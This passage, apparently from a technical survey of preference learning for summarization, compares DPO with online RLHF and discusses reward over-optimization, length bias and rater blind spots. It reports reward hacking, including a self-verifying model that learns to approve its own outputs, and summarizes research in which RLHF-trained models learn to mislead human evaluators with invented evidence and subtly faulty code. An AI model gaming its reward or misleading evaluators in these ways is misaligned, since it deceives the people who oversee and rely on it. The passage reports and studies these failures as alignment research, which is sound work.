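Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in general under three assumptions: both optimizations find the exact best answer, training does not keep the summarizer close to a supervised model, and the reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions as the summarizers' log probabilities. Similarly, when training does keep the summarizer close to a supervised model, reinforcement learning gives the same answer as DPO if the summarizer's network can represent the best of all possible policies.

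They also analysed SPIN, a method that treats each reference as better than the model's own output. They proved that the average update in a simplified version of SPIN is identical to the ordinary likelihood update. The terms from the model's own outputs cancel on average because nothing distinguishes the good outputs from the bad ones. Training on a model's own summaries therefore can't help without some judgment of which are better.

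### The same data, starting model and optimizer

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory on TL;DR, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The offline version trained a supervised summarizer with DPO on the human comparisons. The online version started from the same summarizer, which wrote 25 summaries of each post. A reward model trained on the same human comparisons picked the best and worst summaries of each post, and DPO trained the summarizer on those pairs. Both versions used the same settings and number of training steps.

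The online version did better by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them. A round of online training also improved a summarizer already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human comparisons did.

GPT-4o judged these summaries, on 600 posts, with no human judges. This weakens the evidence, because GPT-4's choices in the earlier DPO study depended on how the researchers worded the question. However, Swamy and colleagues also calculated a measure that combines fit to the human comparisons with closeness to the supervised model. Online training improved this measure too, so the gain did not depend only on GPT-4o's judgments.

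The theory must therefore leave something out, and the researchers tested several possible explanations. Offline training might let the summarizer drift too far from the supervised model when the comparisons cover too few kinds of summary. This probably contributes, but both versions used the same method of limiting drift. Earlier studies had also added a KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap.

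The extra summaries might instead make the best policy easier to find without adding information about people's preferences, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier without changing its solution. If this explained the gain, adding more summaries should increase it. The researchers nearly tripled the online training data by adding posts from the supervised dataset, but the win rate barely changed.

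A reward model might also be better than a summarizer at learning from a mix of summaries by many models. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs of summaries written only by the supervised model and had GPT-4o choose the better summary in each pair. A round of online training still improved the DPO summarizer, which counts against this explanation.

In the same test, however, online training from the supervised model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this result, because both versions now learned from the supervised model's own summaries and differed mainly in the labeller. The result suggests that some of online training's original lead came from replacing other models' summaries with the summarizer's own. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise credits online methods with exposing ranking errors that fixed comparisons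 can hide, although what the model learns still depends on what it can already write.

### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognizing a good answer can be simpler than producing one. A reward model might need only a simple rule to penalize a summary that names a day the post doesn't mention, whereas a summarizer has to choose suitable words at every step.

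A simple rule should take fewer comparisons to learn than a complicated one. Large networks can represent very complicated rules, but training often leads them to simple ones. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, reinforcement learning only has to find the summarizer that scores best under it. Direct training has to search all possible summarizers, including many that would not score best under any simple rule. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, direct training would reach the same result if it searched only the summarizers that score best under some simple rule. They know of no practical way to restrict the search this way without learning the reward first.

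DPO's implied reward is computed from next-word probabilities. The right probability for "Storm" as a first word depends on how good all the summaries beginning with "Storm" could be, so learning this reward is as hard as learning to write good summaries.

The researchers varied the size of the reward model in best-of-N sampling to test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked summaries about as good as those picked by one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This supports the explanation, but the test may have missed modest differences. If accuracy rises with size as slowly as Stiennon and colleagues measured, the largest Pythia model would be only about four percentage points more accurate than the smallest.

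Two further experiments were designed to remove the gap. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which should be about as simple to write as to judge. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.

The other experiment replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L scores. Scoring summaries this way in effect requires knowing the reference for each post, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Online training gave no improvement over offline DPO. A second pass of offline training raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

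The theory predicted both results, but other explanations also fit. Two words leave little room for improvement. Without access to a post's reference, a reward model can only estimate which summary shares more words with it, so its rankings of new summaries may be too inaccurate to help. Any theory in which online training depends on an accurate reward model would predict the same failure.

### An objection from reward model research

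*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. Several studies, including the one by Swamy and colleagues, have found that DPO's implied reward ranks unfamiliar answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. The generation-verification gap could explain this, because DPO has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them.

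Razin and colleagues proved that a DPO model can score answers accurately without becoming much more likely to produce correct ones. DPO's implied reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, so an answer can have a high reward and still be very improbable. For the implied reward to score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin δ, the total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that factor is 7.4. A model that produced one correct answer in a million attempts before training could therefore score every correct answer above every wrong one by that margin and still produce only about seven correct answers in a million.

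A puzzle experiment confirmed that a model can learn to recognize correct answers without being able to produce them. The puzzle requires a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implied reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, yet the model behind the implied reward could not write any valid routes itself.

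Razin and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker ranking to its dependence on exact wording. The probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, so making "closes" more probable after "Storm" can make "shuts" less probable, even though the two summaries mean the same. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for paraphrases. In one test, they trained both kinds of reward to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrased answers, the ordinary reward model remained perfect, but DPO's implied reward was right only about 2% of the time.

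This objection is about why the reward model has an advantage, not whether it has one. An ordinary reward model could help a summarizer because it applies one human judgment to many wordings, whether or not judging is simpler than writing. But it had no advantage when Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, where the implied reward did as well or better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives further theoretical reasons why the two approaches can differ, including limited data and models that cannot represent the right answer.

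### Better targets with the likelihood loss

The experiments with cleaned or rewritten references showed how much likelihood training can gain from better targets. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, created such targets from a very small amount of human feedback. People can use a written comment, but not a comparison, to tell the model what was wrong with a summary.

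The researchers had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, summarize 100 Reddit posts. They wrote a comment on each summary, and InstructGPT produced 20 revisions in response to each comment. A program chose the revision closest in meaning to the comment, since the comments often described what a better summary would contain. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions with the ordinary likelihood loss.

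Human evaluators compared the results with Reddit users' own summaries of 100 other posts. Ties count as half a win, and the standard errors are 4 to 5 points.

| System | Win rate against the Reddit users' summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries | 44% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the chosen revisions | 51% |

Better targets let a supervised model match the Reddit users without any reinforcement learning in this final stage. But most of the improvement over GPT-3 came from fine-tuning on InstructGPT's first summaries, without using the comments. When evaluators compared the two fine-tuned models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time, a lead that could be due to chance.

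There is stronger evidence that the comments improved the targets themselves. Evaluators preferred the chosen revisions to the first summaries 67% of the time (standard error 3 points). The revisions included at least one requested change in 72% of cases, compared with 15% when InstructGPT revised its summaries without seeing the comments.

This success does not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because InstructGPT's earlier training on human feedback had already shaped the targets, and the method worked only with a very large model. In a simpler test of removing particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter models succeeded more than a third of the time and the smaller ones less than a tenth.

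### Using demonstrations as a reward

Reinforcement learning can also use the same human-written answers as supervised training, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of the data. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had a model write eight responses to each request and rewarded each response for being close in meaning to the human-approved one. A separate network measured the similarity, and the researchers collected no human comparisons of responses.

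They tested the method on following general instructions, not on summarization. With 100,000 examples from one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a win rate on AlpacaEval of 21.0% after supervised training, 26.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.7% after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Changing the objective and training on the model's own responses can therefore help even when the human examples stay the same.

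The comparison is partly confounded. The network that measures similarity encodes additional information about which wordings mean the same thing, and supervised training had no access to it. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times as high for this model, so their updates were larger.

Reinforcement learning did not outperform supervised training in every case. With a second dataset, the same Qwen model scored 65.2% on a programming test after supervised training and 56.7% or 62.8% after reinforcement learning, depending on the similarity network. But on a mathematics test, supervised training lowered the model's score from 25.0% to 20.0%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

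Training on a model's own answers also requires a reliable judge. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers and check them against a list of requirements. Without safeguards, the model learned to approve almost everything it wrote. Its reward rose while its accuracy on an independent instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

### When demonstrations provide nearly all the gain

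*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) describes a case in which reinforcement learning added almost nothing after fine-tuning on good demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg built a benchmark of faults in AI training jobs, such as a wrong batch size, in which a program checks each diagnosis and gives partial credit. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 correct answers and then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

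| Training | Average score, difficult tasks | Average score, unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Demonstrations raised the score on the difficult tasks by 51.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding GRPO raised the score on the main task groups chosen for the test by another 0.22 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. On the unfamiliar variants, the gain was 0.33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68.

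The model still had room to improve, but its remaining errors were mostly consistent. On 95 of the 160 difficult tasks that it had not fully solved, three attempts earned the same score. If every response in a group scores 0.75, each score equals the group average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Sagtani and Garg suggest that this is why GRPO did so little, and that GRPO would help more where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

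They recommend collecting demonstrations first, where the cost is reasonable, and then testing whether reinforcement learning improves on the resulting model. Wu and colleagues' results support a similar order for summaries, since the advantage of comparisons was clearest only after the model had learned from about 10,000 human summaries.

But the size of Sagtani and Garg's result probably does not carry over to summarization. Their tasks have checkable answers, whereas a document has no single correct summary. Every demonstration they used was correct, and their reinforcement learning run lasted only 60 steps. Comparisons also still improved Wu and colleagues' models after they had learned from trained writers.

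## What human raters miss and what over-optimization does

More comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts which summary people would choose, but people can choose the worse summary. If raters overlook false claims, more of their comparisons will further train the reward model not to penalize those claims.

### Too much optimization

To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with the TL;DR references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, the reward model predicted ever higher win rates, but the actual win rates fell, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

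The paper prints summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from the supervised model was 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies. Its summary of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a vulgar plea for change. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent repeat many of the same phrases, though they still roughly convey what the posts say. The pleas may be an exaggerated form of the pointless requests for advice that the final reward model of the same size tended to reward.

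### ROUGE as a reward

Training to maximize ROUGE had caused a similar failure three years earlier. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward for a news summarizer. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by taking the most probable word at each step. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other, and less probable otherwise. For 100 CNN/DM articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

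| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing his 100th race for McLaren, the model trained only on ROUGE wrote two good sentences and then broke into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Its summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the likelihood-trained model's summary, because ROUGE-1 counts words that match the reference whether or not they form sentences.

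Keeping the likelihood loss alongside the reward fixed the fragments, since human writers rarely produce them. The workers did not rate accuracy, and the combined training did not ensure it. The summary from combined training describes Button as someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", a claim with no basis in the article.

In a best-of-N comparison, Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the same supervised model and selected the best by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower win rate, than with any of the reward models. Selecting by a poor metric can therefore do harm even when the candidates are fairly ordinary summaries.

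### A formula for the decline

Tracing these curves precisely would take more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model called the gold model. They used its preference labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true result.

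Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold score, set to zero for the initial policy, followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. The table applies the reinforcement learning formula with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4. The score is in standard deviations of the gold model's scores.

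| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.65 |

The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, which is 1.5 here, so d is 4.48 and the divergence, d², is about 20 nats. The score falls back to zero at 148 nats. The formulas imply that, whatever the coefficients, reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at 7.4 times its peak's divergence, and best-of-N at 4 times.

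Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline alone. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. A summary that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true quality 1 point above average. Each extra point of score still adds half a point of expected quality, so the errors make optimization less efficient but never harmful. A fall in true quality requires a worse kind of error, such as a proxy that is badly wrong on text unlike its training data.

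DPO and similar methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, although a simple quadratic in d fit about as well.

### Penalties, fresh comparisons and ensembles

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty, and small changes to its coefficient, β, have large effects. With the same reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence of Stiennon and colleagues' policies from 3.8 to 19 nats. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than stopping training early would. At any given divergence, policies trained with and without it had the same gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, developers still need human judgments of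 the policy's output to find the divergence at which quality peaks.

The best stopping point also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. The logarithm appears because comparisons can at best identify the best of the responses they cover, and the best of a larger group is only slightly better. The highest of 10 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.5 above it, and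 the highest of 1,000 is 3.2.

The formula suggests that collecting more comparisons raises the limit slowly. Ten times the 64,832 comparisons in the TL;DR dataset would raise it by 9% if p is 1 and by 21% if p is 0.001. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, the peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact curve.

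The theorem assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. In practice, they can collect comparisons of summaries from the latest policy, so raters can reject those that exploit the current reward model. Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,700 comparisons before training their final reward models. In nearly half of these, both summaries came from the same policy, which had been trained against the previous reward model. They didn't measure how much these comparisons helped. Gao and colleagues found that training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it at all.

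Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that must all give a summary a high score. This could work for TL;DR, where the two main reward models tended to make different mistakes. Their disagreement can also serve as a warning. They agreed on 78.8% of pairs from the supervised model but only 71.4% from the feedback-trained one, although raters also found the latter pairs harder. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimization. According to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. An ensemble can't catch a mistake that all its members learned from the same comparisons, such as a shared preference for length.

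### Longer answers

The TL;DR reward models favoured longer summaries more than raters did, and other reward models favour length much more strongly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three kinds of task, none of them summarization. They grouped answers into bands of similar length and measured how much of the gain in reward remained within each band. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

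| Task | Average tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Language models judged the answers against those of the supervised model. These judges may favour length too, but that can't fully explain the win rates. On general questions, the length reward produced answers averaging only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight supervised answers gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, because it discouraged repetitive padding and the policy had to add descriptive detail instead. Without the penalty, the length reward's win rate fell to 53%.

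These results raise doubts about how much the learned rewards captured beyond length. The TL;DR results hold up better, since length explained only about a third of the gap between the larger supervised and feedback-trained models. The narrow range of reference lengths and closer supervision of raters may have helped.

Most ways of controlling length had drawbacks. Tripling the KL penalty cut answers to general questions from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred the standard PPO model 55% of the time. Rescaling the rewards during training cut those answers to 128 tokens with almost no loss in judged quality, but clearly hurt performance on conversation. Explicitly penalizing length made training fail on two of the three tasks.

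Singhal and colleagues also balanced the comparisons so that longer answers had no advantage. On general questions, this removed the link between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Augmenting the training data worked better, cutting the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to 0.35 while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. For DPO-style methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

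### Errors that raters overlook

A reward model that perfectly predicted raters' choices would still reproduce their blind spots. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 texts, including news summaries, for ten types of error. Other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source had much less effect.

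Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this. Hosking and colleagues showed workers some responses paired with requests that those responses didn't answer. The workers rightly marked the responses as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their other judgments.

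In one study, researchers instructed models to sound either cautious or authoritative, then compared workers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each error type. The workers missed many factual errors and misrepresentations, and they missed more in the authoritative text. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

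In the storm example, "Storm closes two coastal schools on Thursday" is more specific than the accurate version. A rater who doesn't check the day might prefer it, and training would then make the invented "Thursday" more probable instead of less.

Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence that human feedback makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than a commercial model trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in other ways.

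### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on imperfect judgments makes errors harder to spot. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, programming students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

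The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one learned from chatbot comparisons and one from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
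|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot comparisons | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently, whereas the original model sometimes switched mid-argument from defending one answer to defending the other. Many faulty programs passed every test the students wrote, and the programs were harder to read.

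The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness in a further experiment, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

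A short summary of a short post is easier to check than the output of either task, and these models had only about 7 billion parameters. The risk is greater for summaries of long documents, because a rater with a few minutes can't read the whole source.

Hosking and colleagues recommend training raters and combining several raters' judgments, but they tested neither. The TL;DR data support combining judgments, since majority votes matched the researchers' choices more often than single raters did. Voting removes individual slips but not mistakes that most raters make. Skilled raters also miss errors. The question-answering evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were experienced readers who had practised on examples and earned twice as much for a correct judgment, yet they accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers.

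Wen and colleagues also tried automatic detection, using a classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It did little better than guessing on their own model's errors, although the method works well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Readers who want different things

Some disagreement between raters reflects taste rather than error. In the comparison of freelancers' and Instruct Davinci's summaries described earlier, annotators liked the two equally overall but often disagreed about individual pairs. A single quality score can't represent these differences in taste.

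Suppose 60% of readers always prefer a brief summary and 40% always prefer a fuller one. The Bradley-Terry model scores the brief summary 0.41 higher, just as it would if every reader chose it 60% of the time. If the supervised model writes both versions equally often, the best policy at β = 1 writes them in a ratio of 60 to 40. At β = 0.05, the odds become 1.5 to the 20th power, or about 3,300 to 1, so 40% of readers almost always get the summary they like less.

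More comparisons from the same readers would only confirm the 60–40 split. To check whether their raters' standards changed, Stiennon and colleagues repeated one type of comparison in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant. A stable average can still hide lasting differences between individual raters. For tasks on which people disagree about what is good, the team recommends hiring raters from the groups the model will affect, instead of treating the researchers' judgments as the standard.

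By the same arithmetic, optimization can make a model's outputs less varied even when readers all agree, because a small β turns slight differences in score into large differences in probability. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to counter this. On TL;DR, this raised average scores on automatic measures of diversity over ordinary PPO by 18.3% for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and by 14.4% for one with 3 billion.

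Someone who reads only one summary loses little from reduced variety if that summary is good. Reduced variety limits best-of-N sampling more, because the method can improve on a typical summary only if the candidates differ. Measures of diversity also don't show whether the variety is useful. A summarizer could score well on them by rewording the brief summary in many ways, without writing the fuller one that 40% of readers wanted.

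## Feedback aimed at faithfulness

A false detail need not make a summary less readable, so a rater who compares two summaries without rereading the source may miss it. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an error that a reader could find only by checking the source, a simulated patient record. An AI-written summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for raising the patient's dose of diabetes medication. According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening.

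Suppose raters compare "Storm closes two coastal schools" with the same summary plus an invented "on Thursday". Raters who check the source report always reject the invented day, and the rest choose the more detailed summary 60% of the time. If a quarter of the raters check, the accurate summary wins 55% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it only 0.2 higher. If fewer than one in six check, the false summary wins most of the comparisons.

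Checking summaries by hand is slow and expensive. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that spent over $30,000 on detailed human judgments of 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. Medical Device Network's *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written medical summary, though the study was co-run by a company whose product automates the task. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper feedback that targets faithfulness directly.

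### Rewarding entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Classifiers trained to recognize entailment already existed, and Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used one as a reward. Their classifier, with 11 billion parameters, reads an article and a summary and estimates the probability that the article entails the summary. The reward for a summary is

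R = (1 − α) ln P(entailed) − α ln (policy probability ÷ supervised probability)

The second term is the KL penalty. By the same derivation as for human feedback, the best policy multiplies each summary's supervised probability by P(entailed) raised to the power (1 − α)/α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose P(entailed) is 0.90 for one summary and 0.45 for another. At α = 0.2 the power is 4, and training multiplies the ratio of the first summary's probability to the second's by 16. At α = 0.1 the power is 9, and training multiplies the ratio by 512.

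A summary that copies the article's first sentence always passes an entailment test, because every text entails itself. The KL penalty outweighs the benefit of copying if the supervised model rarely copies. Suppose the supervised model gives the copied sentence a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, which is 2 nats for each of 20 tokens. At α = 0.1, a policy that always copied would incur a penalty of 4, while raising P(entailed) from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.62 to its reward. The penalty would discourage copying much less on CNN/DM, where the references mostly copy from the article and a supervised model learns to copy too.

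Roit and colleagues trained on XSum, where most references contain unsupported content. For 100 test articles, three raters judged each summary. They answered yes or no to each question and had to answer no for even a slight fault. The classifier and length columns cover the whole test set.

| Training | Passed by the classifier | Supported, according to raters | Salient | Concise | Length in tokens |
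|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, on references the classifier passed | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The margins of error on the human ratings are 5 to 6 points. With the weaker penalty, the share of supported summaries doubled. The version with the stronger penalty also sampled its words less randomly, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference between the last two rows.

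The second row is relevant to the choice between better data and reinforcement learning. Roit and colleagues used the same classifier to discard 40% of the training references, and raters found no clear improvement. Using the classifier as a reward worked far better. The reward penalized unsupported summaries that the model itself wrote, whereas filtering can only remove bad references.

The classifier passed nearly 95% of the best policy's summaries, while raters accepted 57%, so the reward could not detect most of the remaining errors. By majority vote, raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, and in 28 of these the fault was a local addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The classifier passed most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it was using facts it had learned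 in training, not just the article. More training against this classifier would not remove such errors.

A policy can also pass an entailment test by including less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of two arrests. In 13, it made a detail vaguer, changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. With the weaker penalty, summaries became 18% shorter and ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8. Raters still found these summaries more salient, so on XSum the policy seems to have lost mostly details that were wrong or that readers did not miss. A smaller summarizer, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward by cutting its summaries to about half the length of the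 references.

Roit and colleagues also compared their method with the TL;DR summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released. The classifier passed 94.1% of summaries from their own supervised model, 94.6% from the model trained on human comparisons, and 99.4% from the model trained on entailment. This comparison favours the entailment reward, because the same classifier supplied the reward and the test. The entailment model had a smaller lead on a separate metric, which generates questions and checks whether the summary and the source give the same answers. On that metric, the three models scored 74.3, 74.2 and 77.6 respectively. The human-feedback summaries were also about 40% longer than those trained on entailment, which gave them more chances to include an error.

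### Edits and written corrections

A person who corrects a summary shows which words were wrong. If an editor deletes "on Thursday" from the storm summary, the versions before and after the edit form a comparison that DPO can train on. Both begin with "Storm closes two coastal schools", so the probabilities of those words cancel in the loss, leaving only the choice between ending the summary there and adding "on Thursday". Training on an ordinary comparison between two differently worded summaries also changes the probabilities of many words that had nothing to do with the rater's choice.

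Written comments can explain a fault as well as locate it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians marked 133 of 208 AI summaries of real patient records as positive and 75 as negative, and commented on 147 of the 208. The complaints included length, missing or irrelevant information, and errors, which a negative mark alone could not distinguish. To train on comments, developers first have to turn them into revised summaries, as Scheurer and colleagues did.

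Editors correct only the errors they notice, and training treats the text they leave alone as acceptable. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot in which an AI tool drafted summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited the AI summaries less than physician-written ones, but the attending physicians who reviewed the AI summaries found more inaccuracies in them. A model trained on the residents' edits would learn to keep the errors they had missed. Training could also reward fluent, confident prose that discourages editing.

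Some researchers instead have language models edit good summaries to add errors. Song and colleagues tested one such dataset of about 5,000 pairs, built for clinical summaries, by training Llama 3 8B on it with DPO. On their test set of news, meetings and other documents, the average of three automatic quality scores fell from 0.632 to 0.624. The score for faithfulness, which the edits targeted, fell from 0.864 to about 0.79. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's small size and clinical focus. Size can't be the whole explanation, because 5,000 pairs of real model summaries from their own dataset raised the average to 0.702. Another possible cause is that artificial errors differ from the ones a summarizer makes.

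### Language models as judges

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested it on TL;DR. They gave a large model, PaLM 2 L, a post and two summaries, and had it write out its reasoning about coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then asked which summary was better and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the summaries affected the answer, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these probabilities and then applied reinforcement learning as usual.

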